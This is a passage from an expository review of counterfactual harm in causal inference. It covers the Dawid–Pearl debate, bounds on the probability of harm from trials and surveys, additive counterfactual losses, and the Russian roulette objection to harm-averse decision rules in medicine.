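The argument resumed after Dawid published a full account of his decision-theoretic approach in 2021. The approach uses a variable to record whether somebody assigned the treatment or it came about in the ordinary way. A causal assumption is then a claim that some probability is the same in both cases. For example, we might assume that a patient with given test results is equally likely to recover on a drug whether she chose it or a trial assigned it to her.

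Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, calls this a "coherent, self-contained framework" for questions about interventions, although he thinks researchers using it still rely on causal diagrams without admitting it. His main objection is that it excludes every counterfactual question, including those in his own work on personalized treatment. He argues that people store causal knowledge as a record of what each thing "listens to", that we can write this record as a mathematical function, and that we can derive counterfactuals from such functions.

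In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality: Response to Pearl*, Dawid (2022) says he thinks structural causal models are unnecessary for reasoning about interventions and run into "unresolvable ambiguities" when used for counterfactuals. He asks why we should assume that only the background variables stay the same between the actual world and the imagined one, and he knows of no one who has tried to justify that assumption in an application.

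It is fair to ask whether the unchosen outcome is a fact at all, because the answer can decide whether an action is harmful, as it did for Alice's $10 trade. Pearl may well be right that people store causal knowledge as functions, but they can think that way about a process that is partly random.

Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on: "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, questions Dawid's focus on decisions without taking a side on counterfactuals. He says many studies aim to establish a scientifically interesting relationship and support actual decisions only indirectly, if at all. If so, Dawid may be right that a doctor never needs counterfactuals to choose a treatment, but he would not thereby have shown that science can do without them.

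### A compromise for a world with chance

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't assume the world is deterministic, and with Pearl that counterfactuals can still have a precise meaning.

Pearl's method turns any model with chance in it into a deterministic one by adding a background variable that records each patient's type. If an allergy explains why a drug kills some patients, that variable stands for something real. If nothing explains it, the type "killed by the drug" is a label we added to make the equations deterministic. Beckers allows only variables that correspond to real properties.

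He also argues that this restriction can rule out a deterministic model even when the underlying world is deterministic. Suppose that, in the most detailed possible description of a process, a cause takes the value 1, 2 or 3, and the effect always equals the cause. A coarser description records only whether the cause is 1. When it isn't, the effect may be 2 or 3, and the coarser description doesn't determine which. We could add a variable that distinguishes 2 from 3, but Beckers requires every combination of values to be possible, so the variable would also need at least two values when the cause is 1. That would split the value 1 into two states, which contradicts the assumption that the original description was as detailed as possible.

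A critic could reject the rule about combinations, or deny that a most detailed description exists. Beckers also argues, less technically, that nobody has decided how concepts such as "inflation" or "being grateful" correspond to microscopic states, so we have no underlying deterministic model to consult.

Beckers's proposal applies to causally complete models, which leave out no cause of the outcome. Once we know the values of all the causes, any remaining variation is chance, and Beckers treats Y_0 and Y_1 as independent. Suppose a patient takes treatment 2 and dies, and the complete set of causes had given her a 50% chance of surviving untreated. Her death shows how chance turned out in the process that took place, but it provides no information about a process that never happened, so her chance of surviving untreated remains 50%.

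Beckers describes the independence as a formal device that stops an imaginary outcome from carrying information, and he doesn't claim that the unchosen outcome is real. Dawid briefly suggested the same thing in 2000, proposing to treat outcomes as "conditionally independent across complementary universes" given all the relevant background facts.

This makes it possible to calculate harm. Let u stand for the values of all the causes apart from the treatment. Watson and Beckers give the probability that a treatment harms a patient with those values as

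P(H | u) = P(Y_0 = 1 | u) × P(Y_1 = 0 | u)

The first factor is her chance of surviving untreated, and the second is her chance of dying if treated. We average their product over u to get P(H) for everybody. If researchers can measure all the causes, a trial can estimate both factors, and counterfactual harm becomes an interventional quantity.

### The two treatments again

Now suppose that no hidden factors affect how patients respond to treatments 1 and 2. Survival is pure chance, with a probability of 50% for every untreated patient and 80% for every patient given either treatment. Both treatments then have a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Richens and colleagues introduced counterfactual harm to explain why doctors prefer treatment 1, but equal harms give doctors no reason to prefer it.

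The difference returns if hidden factors matter. In the original model, robustness, resistance and allergy determine every outcome, so each probability in the formula is 0 or 1. Averaging over patients then gives the earlier figures of 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

There are also cases in between. Say that robust patients, who make up half of the total, have a 90% chance of surviving untreated, and the others have a 10% chance. Treatment 1 raises these chances to 98% and 62%, while treatment 2 gives everybody an 80% chance. The survival rates among all patients are still 50%, 80% and 80%. The table adds a sugar pill that has no effect on anyone's chances:

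| What determines survival | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 | Harm of the sugar pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Chance and robustness | 0.028 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Hidden factors alone, as in the original model | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

A trial would give the same survival rates for every row of the table. The rows vary in how much real differences between patients make their chances of surviving with and without the treatment rise and fall together. When these chances move together, the patients likely to die on the treatment are mostly those who would have died anyway, so the harm is lower. The quantity φ that Richens and colleagues vary in their impossibility proof is the covariance between the two chances, and it has to be 0 if survival is a matter of chance alone.

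Their theorem then loses its force. If q is the survival rate without treatment and s is the rate with it, the harm is q(1 − s), so the treatment that saves more people also does less harm. An agent could count survivors, add a tiny bonus for the default to break ties, and never take a strictly harmful action. A harm-averse agent would also rank treatments by survival, as Dawid and Senn do. The only difference is that it would require a minimum improvement over no treatment. If q is 50%, an agent with λ = 1 requires a survival rate above about 67%, and one with λ = 2 requires more than 75%.

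### What each side can still object

The sugar pill's score is a problem for the compromise. If survival depends on chance alone, a pill that does nothing has two and a half times the harm of a treatment that saves lives, because a patient might die after taking the pill and yet, in an independent draw, have survived without it. Watson and Beckers accept that almost every treatment has some harm when outcomes depend on chance. They suggest choosing λ with the harm of an ineffective treatment in mind, since a λ chosen for deterministic models would be too demanding. But for any λ above 0, the agent still prefers giving nothing to giving a pill that makes no difference.

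A defender of harm aversion could avoid this by counting only reductions in a patient's chance of survival, given all the causes. By this measure, the sugar pill and treatment 1 do no harm in any row of the table. Treatment 2's harm is 0 if survival is chance alone, 0.05 in the middle row, where it lowers robust patients' chances from 90% to 80%, and 0.1 in the original model. This measure matches most people's reactions better than the product formula does. It is also what Sarvet and Stensrud's interventionist harm would become if a doctor could measure every cause. The two sides would then disagree about whether to count harm to patients whom nobody can yet identify, and neither would need to claim that unchosen outcomes exist.

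Suppose the doctors who prefer treatment 1 learned that allergic reactions occur purely at random and that no patient is robust. If they still preferred treatment 1, they would be objecting to deaths from the drug itself, which a trial can count. If they became indifferent, their preference must have depended on a belief about hidden differences between patients. A laboratory might one day detect such differences, so they are not metaphysical.

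Dawid could reply that a doctor never knows whether her list of causes is complete. Beckers admits that his method is useful in practice only where people can establish completeness. Unlike patients, his main examples are systems that people have built, such as computer programs.

Pearl could object that Beckers is too quick to call something chance. Before anybody knew about allergies, deaths on treatment 2 would have looked random, and a doctor who thought her list was complete would have been wrong. She would also have given treatment 1 a harm of 0.1, then had to lower it to 0 when somebody discovered robustness, even though the treatment's effect on her patients had not changed.

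A doctor can't tell from a trial whether the remaining variation is due to chance or to an undiscovered cause. Watson and Beckers prove that if hidden factors are possible, models with chance and models without it allow exactly the same joint distributions of potential outcomes. So if she gives up determinism but can't rule out hidden factors, she is no closer to knowing the harm of treatment 1, which could still be anything from 0 to 0.2.

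## What data can establish about counterfactual harm

From a trial, researchers can conclude only that P(H) lies between 0 and 0.2. That range is too wide to distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2, but it rules out a value of 0.3, and researchers can sometimes narrow it with other data.

### What a trial alone can establish

Let p be the survival rate with a treatment and q the rate without it. Everyone whom the treatment kills would have survived untreated, so P(H) can't be larger than q. All of these people also die when treated, so P(H) can't be larger than 1 − p. At the other end, P(H) can't be negative, and because P(B) − P(H) equals p − q, it can't be smaller than q − p. Together these limits give

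max{0, q − p} ≤ P(H) ≤ min{q, 1 − p}

In Mueller and Pearl's hypothetical trial, 49% of patients recover with the drug and 21% without it. The probability of harm, P(H), is then between 0 and 0.21. The probability of benefit, P(B), is always 0.28 larger, so it is between 0.28 and 0.49. Both ends of each interval fit the trial, so a better analysis of the same two recovery rates can't narrow either one.

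The width of the interval is the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q, so the interval is narrow when one outcome is rare in either arm of the trial. If only 2% of patients survive a disease untreated, then for any treatment, at most 2% of all patients would die with it but live without it. The interval is widest when survival is close to 50% in both arms. A trial determines P(H) exactly only if everyone in one arm has the same outcome, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs".

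The same uncertainty affects the "number needed to treat", a statistic that doctors use every day. It is the average number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one death, and researchers usually calculate it as 1 divided by the ATE, which gives about 3.6 here. Mueller and Pearl object that preventing a death is a counterfactual notion, so the calculation should use P(B) instead of the ATE. If the drug also kills people, it must save more of them to produce the same ATE, and the number needed to treat could be as low as 2.

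### Adding records of what people choose

*Personalized Decision Making* combines the trial with a survey of people who decided for themselves whether to take the drug. Differences between people who take a drug and people who don't normally make such surveys misleading, but they are useful here because people's choices may reflect something about how the drug would affect them.

The invented survey covers 2,000 men. Of the 1,400 who take the drug, 980 survive, and of the 600 who go without it, 420 survive. The survival rate is 70% in both groups, whereas in the trial it was 49% with the drug and 21% without it.

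We can see how this fixes P(H) by dividing the men into "choosers", who would take the drug if free to choose, and "decliners", who would not. The trial assigned the drug at random, so each arm should contain 70% choosers and 30% decliners. Choosers who get the drug in the trial should survive at the same rate as choosers in the survey, which is 70%. They contribute 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 to the survival rate in the drug arm. That is the whole arm's survival rate, so none of the decliners who got the drug can have survived. In the other arm, decliners should also survive at their survey rate of 70%, contributing 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. That is again the whole arm's survival rate, so no chooser survived without the drug.

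| Men | Share | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | 70% | 70% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Decliners | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| All men | 100% | 49% | 21% | 49% | 21% |

Everyone who chooses the drug would die without it, so it can't harm any of them. Everyone who declines it would die with it, so it can't save any of them. The probability of benefit, P(B), is therefore 0.49, and the probability of harm, P(H), is 0.21, as Mueller and Pearl report.

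Tian and Pearl's general formula, from 2000, covers any combination of trial and survey. Dawid and Senn derive the same limits by treating a person's preference as a background feature, so that we can apply the trial bounds to choosers and decliners separately and then add the results, weighted by the size of each group. Let r be the overall survival rate in the survey, and let A be the share of people surveyed who either took the drug and died or went without it and lived. Then

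max{0, q − p, r − p, q − r} ≤ P(H) ≤ min{q, 1 − p, A, q − p + 1 − A}

For the lower limit, suppose we treat everyone instead of letting people choose. Only the decliners' outcomes can change, so if survival falls from r to p, the drug must kill at least r − p of the population, all of them decliners. Similarly, if survival is lower when people choose than when nobody gets the drug, it must kill at least q − r, all of them choosers. For the upper limit, anyone the drug would kill either took it and died or went without it and lived, so P(H) can't exceed A. Anyone it would save belongs to the remaining 1 − A, which limits P(B) and gives the last term.

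For the men, r is 0.70, so the lower limit is 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21. The upper limit is q, which is also 0.21.

The invented data for women show how much the conclusion about harm depends on the survey. The women's trial results are almost the same as the men's, with 48.9% surviving with the drug and 21% without it. But in the survey, only 27% of the women who choose the drug survive, while 70% of those who decline it do. The same arithmetic shows that choosers never survive without the drug and that decliners always survive with it, so the drug harms no women, and P(B) is 0.279. Letting women choose would also be a bad policy, because only 39.9% of them would survive, compared with 48.9% if every woman took the drug.

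Even terrible survey results can help show that a drug harms nobody. Mueller and Pearl's other drug has a 90% survival rate in both arms of its trial. Suppose that in the survey everyone who took it died and everyone who avoided it lived. The drug saved nobody who took it, and it couldn't have saved the others, who lived without it. P(B) is therefore 0, and because the ATE is also 0, so is P(H). The people who took the drug and died would have died anyway. If everybody in the survey had survived instead, r − p would be 0.1, and we would know that the drug kills 10% of people and saves another 10%.

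### How far to trust the combination

These calculations assume that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people, and that a man's outcome on the drug would be the same whether he chose it or was assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge in a footnote that trials create fears and expectations that can change how patients respond, and that trials recruit by strict health criteria.

Dawid and Senn think the first assumption is highly implausible. They cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis, which compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen in some centres and with ibuprofen in others. The two groups of centres followed nearly identical protocols, yet patients on lumiracoxib had different outcomes in each. A trial and a survey will usually differ much more than these two groups did.

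The data can reveal some failures of these assumptions. The survival rate in the drug arm can't be lower than the share of all people surveyed who took the drug and survived, because those people would also have survived in the trial. The men's data only just pass this check, since both figures are 0.49. If 71% of the choosers had survived instead of 70%, the decliners' calculated survival rate on the drug would have been negative.

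Sampling error matters for the same reason. With 1,000 men in each arm of the trial and 2,000 in the survey, the estimate that no decliner survives on the drug has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so real data of this size wouldn't determine P(H) exactly. The conclusion that the drug kills some men is much better supported. The margin of error on r − p is only about 4 points, and even allowing for that, P(H) would be at least 0.17.

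### When the two analyses find the same harm

Mueller and Pearl use the men's data to argue that only a counterfactual analysis reveals the danger, because the average treatment effect is positive for men as a whole. But an interventionist who divides the men by preference also finds the danger, since the drug lowers survival from 70% to 0% among men who would decline it.

Mueller and Pearl suggest looking for a biological marker that identifies the men whom the drug would kill. They calculate that withholding the drug from those men would bring total survival to 70%. The calculation is correct, but letting the men choose does at least as well, because their own preferences already identify the men whom the drug would kill.

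Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the agreement between the two analyses is general. They say that an analysis detects harm when the data rule out its absence. For a counterfactual analyst, this means that the lowest value of P(H) compatible with the data is above 0. For an interventionist, it means that the data show a negative average effect on survival in some group. Their theorem has a part for each kind of data:

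- With a trial alone, the counterfactual analyst detects harm if and only if the ATE is negative.
- With a trial and a survey that researchers can properly combine, she detects harm if and only if the average effect is negative among choosers or among decliners.

With a trial alone, the lower limit on P(H) is above 0 only if q is larger than p. With a survey as well, it is above 0 only if q − p, r − p or q − r is positive. The difference r − p is the decliners' share of the population multiplied by the amount the drug lowers their survival, and q − r is the same quantity for choosers. If q − p is positive, r − p or q − r must be positive too, because they add up to q − p.

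Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual logic is "entirely unnecessary" for detecting harm. They also show that whenever such data fix P(H) at a positive value, within each of the two groups either nobody is harmed or nobody benefits.

Analysts can agree about whether there is harm but disagree about what to do. If a man arrives unconscious and nobody knows whether he would have wanted the drug, the interventionist still gives it to him and an analyst with λ = 2 still withholds it.

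### Harm that remains possible

The theorem covers only harm that the data prove, not harm that is merely consistent with them. Of every hundred patients, Treatment 2 kills ten who would have lived without it, but its trial shows only that survival rises from 50% to 80%, so neither analyst detects any harm.

A survey wouldn't help either, because the allergic reaction to treatment 2 is unforeseeable. If patients have no idea whether they are allergic, those who choose the treatment will be just like those who decline it. Survival in each group will then rise from 50% to 80% with treatment, and P(H) will still be between 0 and 0.2. Surveys can reveal harm only when people's choices are related to how they would respond, and a cautious doctor probably worries most about the harms that people can't foresee.

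Harm that is possible but unproven matters only to the harm-averse analyst, because her decision may depend on where P(H) lies in its interval.

### Which preferences a trial can serve

*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, by Benedikt Koch and Kosuke Imai, establishes exactly which preferences about unchosen outcomes depend only on quantities that a trial can estimate. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. A counterfactual loss can depend on the action and on all of a person's potential outcomes. It is additive if we can write the loss of action d as

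g(Y_0, Y_1, …) + w_0(d, Y_0) + w_1(d, Y_1) + …

where each w involves only one potential outcome. The function g can combine the outcomes in any way, but it doesn't depend on the action, so it cancels when we compare actions.

Suppose that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded features, and that each action has some chance of being taken. Koch and Imai prove that the data then identify the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. Identifying the expected loss itself also requires that the loss can be written without g.

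One direction of the proof is easy. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of each w depends on the distribution of a single potential outcome. For the other direction, take two actions and two outcomes, and let D(Y_0, Y_1) be the loss from treating a patient minus the loss from not treating her. Now change the coupling as in the proof of the impossibility theorem, by adding φ to the shares of patients who survive either way and die either way, and subtracting φ from the shares whom the treatment saves and kills. The survival rates stay the same, but the expected value of D changes by

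φ × [D(1, 1) + D(0, 0) − D(1, 0) − D(0, 1)]

The data can identify the expected value only if the bracket is 0. For an agent that counts survivors, D is Y_0 − Y_1 and the bracket is 0 + 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. For an agent that counts harm, D is Y_0(1 − Y_1), which is 1 for a patient whom the treatment kills and 0 for everyone else. The bracket is then −1, so every change in the coupling changes the expected harm.

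Multiplying out the harm term for a treatment a shows where the trouble comes from:

Y_0(1 − Y_a) = Y_0 − Y_0 Y_a

The harm term, Y_0(1 − Y_a), and the benefit term, Y_a(1 − Y_0), both contain the product Y_0 Y_a, whose average is the share of people who survive either way. A trial gives the average of Y_0 but not this share, which depends on the coupling between Y_0 and Y_a. If harm and benefit have equal weight, the products cancel and leave Y_a − Y_0, whose average is the average treatment effect (ATE). If harm has extra weight, part of the product remains. Koch and Imai find the same for a loss that can treat killing a patient as worse than failing to save her. The loss is additive only when the two count equally.

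### What additive losses still allow

Koch and Imai prove that, with only two actions, every additive loss ranks the actions the same way as some loss that depends only on what actually happens. Suppose a doctor gets one point if her patient lives and loses half a point if the patient would have lived under the other action. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, her score is 1.5 times the outcome of the action she takes, minus half the sum of the outcomes under both actions. That sum is the same whatever she does, so she ranks the actions as she would if she only counted survivors.

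With three or more actions, additive losses can express a new kind of preference. In Koch and Imai's main example, a judge can release an arrestee (action 0), release her under electronic supervision (action 1), or detain her until trial (action 2). The outcome is 1 if the arrestee commits no new crime, and detention always prevents crime. The judge wants to avoid crime but also regrets imposing a harsh measure on someone who would have committed no crime under a milder one.

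Suppose a crime counts as a loss of 10, supervision as a loss of 1, and detention as a loss of 2. If an arrestee would have committed no crime when released, the judge's regret is 1 for supervision and 4 for detention. In each of two towns, 80% of arrestees commit no crime under supervision. If all arrestees were released, 20% would commit no crime in the first town and 50% in the second.

| Action | Loss without regret, first town | Loss without regret, second town | Loss with regret, first town | Loss with regret, second town |
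|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Supervise | 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Detain | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |

A judge who feels regret detains people in the first town and supervises them in the second. No loss based only on actual outcomes can reproduce these choices, because supervision has the same results in both towns, and so does detention. Yet the judge needs only the three crime rates to decide, and a trial can measure them.

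So a trial can be enough for a judge who cares about needless detention, even though that concern is counterfactual, because the regret depends on a single unchosen outcome. If she also wants an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, that penalty is proportional to (1 − Y_0)Y_1. This is again a product of both potential outcomes, so the trial can no longer identify its average.

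### When an upper limit is enough

Watson and Beckers point out that a harm-averse doctor doesn't always need to know P(H). She treats if P(B) is larger than (1 + λ)P(H). Since P(B) is ATE + P(H), this is the same as

P(H) < ATE / λ

If the largest P(H) compatible with the data is below ATE/λ, she can treat without knowing the exact P(H). Dividing the ATE by that largest P(H) gives the highest λ at which the data clearly justify treatment.

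This affects an example that Dawid and Senn use to show how little such data tell us. The trial results are again 49% and 21%, and a survey places P(H) between 0 and 0.12. Dawid and Senn say that the doctor would have to resolve the ambiguity, for instance by taking the midpoint, and might then go against the ordinary rule. But with their value of λ = 2, she treats if P(H) is below 0.14, which holds across the whole interval, so she makes the same choice as Dawid and Senn. She remains undecided only if λ is above 2.33.

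Watson and Beckers also invent a survey that leaves her with a harder decision. The trial is the same, and 70% of people surveyed choose the drug. Of these, 40% recover, while 46.7% of the decliners recover without it. By the same arithmetic as for the men, the drug raises recovery from 10% to 40% among choosers and from 46.7% to 70% among decliners. Neither kind of analysis detects any harm. How much harm aversion the data can satisfy depends on what else the doctor assumes:

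| Data and assumptions | Largest possible P(H) | Largest tolerable λ | Decision at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0.21 | 1.33 | Undecided |
| Trial and survey | 0.16 | 1.75 | Undecided |
| Trial and survey, with stochastic monotonicity | 0.115 | 2.44 | Treat |
| Trial and survey, with monotonicity | 0 | Unlimited | Treat |

To use the trial alone, the doctor assumes only that its results apply to her patients. To add the survey, she also assumes that the two sources can be combined, which she can partly test by checking that no rate in the trial is lower than the matching share in the survey. These data easily meet that condition. The upper limit is then min{0.10, 0.60} for choosers and min{0.467, 0.30} for decliners. Weighted by group size, these add up to 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.16.

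Monotonicity is the assumption that the treatment harms nobody, so it identifies the amount of harm only by setting it to zero. Under this assumption, anyone who would survive untreated also survives with treatment. The product Y_0 Y_a therefore equals Y_0, and every counterfactual loss becomes additive.

Stochastic monotonicity is weaker, and it makes sense only if chance still affects outcomes once we know all the hidden causes. It means that, whatever a patient's hidden causes are, the treatment never lowers her chance of recovery. A patient whose chance rises from 50% to 60% may still be unlucky and die on the treatment, though she might have lived without it, so P(H) can be above 0. If a group's recovery rate is b with treatment and c without it, the most harm this assumption allows in the group is

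c(1 − b) / (c + 1 − b)

This gives 0.086 for choosers, 0.183 for decliners, and 0.115 overall. Watson and Beckers prove that the assumption can at most halve the upper limit on harm, so it can at most double the λ that a doctor can satisfy.

### What the tests can't tell us

Both kinds of monotonicity have the same test. The survival rate in the survey has to lie between the two rates in the trial:

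p ≥ r ≥ q

In the last example r is 0.42, which lies between 0.21 and 0.49, so both assumptions pass. For the men r is 0.70, so both fail, which is the correct result because the drug kills 21% of men.

The test can't distinguish monotonicity from stochastic monotonicity, yet the largest tolerable λ is unlimited under monotonicity and 2.44 under stochastic monotonicity. Passing the test also shows only that some model with the assumption fits the data. Suppose half of patients choose a treatment at random, and it raises survival from 50% to 80%. The survey will show 65% survival and pass the test, even if 20% of all patients would die with the treatment but live without it. Stochastic monotonicity would then put the upper limit on P(H) at about 0.14, when the true value is 0.2. A doctor with λ = 2 treats only if P(H) is below 0.3/2 = 0.15, so she would treat based on the upper limit but refuse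 if she knew the true value.

In the worst case that Watson and Beckers describe under stochastic monotonicity, 30% of the choosers recover only if treated, and the other 70% have a one-in-seven chance of recovering whether or not they take the drug. All the harm among choosers falls on that 70%, even though the drug leaves their chance of recovery unchanged and can affect only which of them recover. A doctor who thinks of harm as lowering somebody's chances would say that this drug harms nobody and would treat at any λ. Stochastic monotonicity therefore helps a doctor who counts bad luck as harm, but it does so by ruling out the allergic reactions that made harm aversion attractive.

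Watson and Beckers study other assumptions that narrow the interval more sharply but can mislead. In one experiment, they use census records to estimate how often a bachelor's degree raises a person's income above $50,000. They fit a model that includes age, then hide age from the analysis. They assume that every hidden type of person has at least some minimum chance of each outcome and of having or lacking a degree. With the correct minimum for their model, about 12%, the width of the interval for P(B) shrinks from 0.161 to 0.030. But the data are compatible with minimums up to about 16%, and an analyst who chose too high a minimum could get an interval that misses the true value. Watson and Beckers suggest reporting results for a range of minimums.

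When neither kind of analysis detects harm, the lower limit on P(H) is 0. The data can then show a harm-averse doctor that she should treat, or leave her undecided, but they can never show that she should refuse. If she refuses, she is relying on a belief about how the treatment works or on a policy of assuming the worst.

### When background variables settle the answer

Dawid and Senn show that when a trial records some background feature of its patients, the data determine P(H) if and only if, in every group with the same value of that feature, the outcome of at least one action is certain. The feature doesn't need to predict the outcomes of both actions.

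In Richens and colleagues' model, a laboratory test for robustness would be especially useful. Robust patients always survive untreated, and the rest never do. With such a test, a trial of treatment 1 would show that all robust patients survive on it, so it harms nobody. A trial of treatment 2 would show that 20% of robust patients die on it, and since half of all patients are robust, P(H) is 0.1. A harm-averse doctor could then prefer treatment 1 without an untestable assumption about the coupling.

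A test for allergy would also be enough to determine P(H) for treatment 2. Allergic patients always die on it, and half of them would have survived untreated, so P(H) is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. We would not need to know which allergic patients would have survived. But a test for resistance would not show whether treatment 1 does harm. Half of resistant patients survive with it and half without it, so it might kill anywhere from none to half of them, and P(H) could still be between 0 and 0.2.

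We can know what would have happened to a particular patient under a different action only if our measurements of her make that outcome certain. For example, if robust patients always survive without treatment 2, then a robust patient who dies on it would have lived without it. The measurements must describe her as she was before treatment, and we need evidence from similar patients who didn't get treatment 2.

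When an outcome is nearly certain, the data still confine P(H) to a narrow interval. If 99% of the patients in a group survive untreated, the interval for P(H) in that group is at most 0.01 wide.

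## Whether aversion to counterfactual harm gives coherent choices

Even if a doctor knew exactly how many patients a treatment would kill who would otherwise have lived, she would still have to decide whether that number should affect her choice. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, describe a choice between two guns in which harm aversion seems to lead to an absurd decision. Sawant and Stensrud use their three tuberculosis treatments to argue that it can also make a doctor's preferences circular.

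### Two guns

A player has to spin the cylinder of a gun with six chambers and one bullet, then fire it at himself. Somebody offers him a gun with seven chambers and one bullet instead. Switching lowers his risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7, so it seems obvious that he should switch.

To apply a harm-averse rule, we also need to know how his outcomes with the two guns are coupled. Gelman and Mikhaeil assume that they are independent:

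| With the six-chamber gun | With the seven-chamber gun | Players per 42 |
|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 30 |
| dies | lives | 6 |
| lives | dies | 5 |
| dies | dies | 1 |

Out of 42 players, switching saves six and kills five who would have lived. Gelman and Mikhaeil give half a point for each player saved and subtract a whole point for each player killed, which corresponds to a harm aversion λ of 1. Switching then scores

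0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

and the rule tells the player to keep the deadlier gun. It gives this advice whenever harm counts for more than 6/5, or 1.2 times, as much as benefit, which means for any λ above 0.2.

Offering him guns with more chambers shows how strong the effect is. A gun with n chambers saves him with probability (1/6)(n − 1)/n and kills him when he would have lived with probability (5/6)/n, so he switches only if n is greater than 6 + 5λ. With λ = 1, he switches only to a gun with at least 12 chambers. With λ = 100, the value that Richens and colleagues thought appropriate for choosing a dose of aripiprazole, he would keep a gun that kills one player in six unless the alternative had at least 507 chambers.

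The objection therefore applies to harm-penalized utility (utility minus λ times counterfactual harm) when the six-chamber gun is the default. If the default is not playing, every death counts as harm. The six-chamber gun then scores 5/6 − λ/6 and the seven-chamber gun 6/7 − λ/7, so the safer gun scores higher for every λ. But in medicine the natural default is often the existing treatment, and a doctor then faces the same problem as a player whose default is the six-chamber gun.

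The result also depends on a detail of how the guns work that should not matter to the player. Suppose a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the gun he is holding fires if the number is below that gun's risk. Anyone who would survive the six-chamber gun would then also survive the seven-chamber gun, so switching harms nobody and even the most harm-averse player switches. If each gun has its own random number, the harm goes back to 5/42. His risks are 1/6 and 1/7 either way, but with λ = 1 he switches only if the guns share a random number.

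### Repairing the rule

One way to make the choices coherent is to weigh harm and benefit equally, or more generally to score only what actually happens. Gelman and Mikhaeil consider this "too easy", because it gives up the principle the rule was meant to express.

They prefer to keep the unequal weights and change the potential outcomes. Instead of fixing whether a player would survive each gun, they give him a *chance* of surviving it. We first work out the two chances, 5/6 and 6/7, and only then compare them and apply the weights:

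0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84

This is positive, so he switches. The order of comparing and averaging matters because only cases in which somebody is worse off count as harm. If we compare outcomes before averaging, the five players in 42 count as harmed, but if we average first, there is no harm because the seven-chamber gun is better for everybody.

Beckers points out that Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the two outcomes as independent whether the probabilities represent ignorance or real chance. His own account of counterfactuals also treats them as independent when the probabilities represent real chance. But his compromise doesn't solve the roulette problem, because multiplying the chances gives the same harm as before, 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Averaging first amounts to counting only reductions in a person's chance of survival, which was the alternative to Beckers's formula in section 5.

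The repair doesn't remove harm aversion in every case. In another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples, a snakebite is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote works perfectly except in the one patient in six who has a certain genetic condition. A new one works perfectly except in the one in seven who has a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but the five patients in 42 whom switching to the new one would kill differ from the others in their genes. Because genes fully determine each patient's outcome under either antidote, averaging over chance changes nothing, and a doctor with λ = 1 keeps the current antidote.

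Gelman and Mikhaeil think reluctance to switch makes more sense here, and compare it to many people's reluctance to sacrifice one person to save several. But without a genetic test, each patient would still improve her own chances by taking the new antidote.

Gelman and Mikhaeil also describe a case that is hard to classify. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but it could act to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome is fixed, but the numbers are unrelated to anything else about the customers. They say it could make sense to treat these outcomes as random. So whether to average first depends partly on why we care about harm, not only on whether the process involves chance.

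To use this repair, Richens and colleagues would have to extend their framework so that the modeller specifies which background variables describe the person and which describe luck. Their models don't make this distinction, so a spin of the cylinder enters the equations in the same way as an allergy.

### The same numbers in a hospital

Koch and colleagues reply that advice that is absurd in a game may be sensible elsewhere. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they apply the guns' probabilities to two medical treatments. About 83% of patients survive with standard care and 86% with an experimental drug. If a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are independent, the drug saves 14% of all patients and kills another 12% who would have lived with standard care. They think a physician might reasonably stay with standard care, either to avoid doing harm or because she fears a malpractice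 suit. They add that an ordinary utility can give silly advice too, since it will also recommend the six-chamber gun if it includes a large enough penalty for switching guns.

Harm aversion is easier to accept in the hospital example because we naturally imagine that the 12% have something in common, such as an allergy. If they do, the example is equivalent to the snakebite case, where Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that harm aversion can make sense. If deaths on both treatments are pure luck, the physician's choice is no different from the player's. Fear of malpractice suits may explain her choice, but it is a reason to protect herself, not her patient.

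The August revision uses a bail decision as its example. Many people think it is worse to jail someone who would have committed no crime than to release someone who goes on to commit one. This counterfactual preference doesn't seem irrational. But if jail always prevents crime, the preference amounts to the regret about needless detention from section 6, which a randomized trial can measure. So we can't conclude from this example whether a preference should also depend on the coupling, as the roulette player's does.

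In *The Application Matters*, a post on Gelman's blog that answers the hospital version, Mikhaeil (2026) concedes that an argument from intuition has limits. The roulette example may show only that people don't want to avoid harm in this way when playing roulette. He then asks whether doctors want to, since so much of this literature appeals to "first, do no harm".

Mikhaeil argues that they don't. The phrase "first, do no harm" is not in the Hippocratic Oath, and Cedric Smith has traced it to the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham. The physician Louis Lasagna observed that a doctor who obeyed it literally would deny important treatment to everyone, because only inert remedies are sure to be harmless. A Hippocratic text does include the instruction "to help, or at least to do no harm", but Mikhaeil reads this as a commitment to the individual patient and to the standards of a craft,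 not as a rule for how many patients a doctor must save for each one she kills. He adds that in modern medical ethics, it is largely the patient who weighs the risks and benefits.

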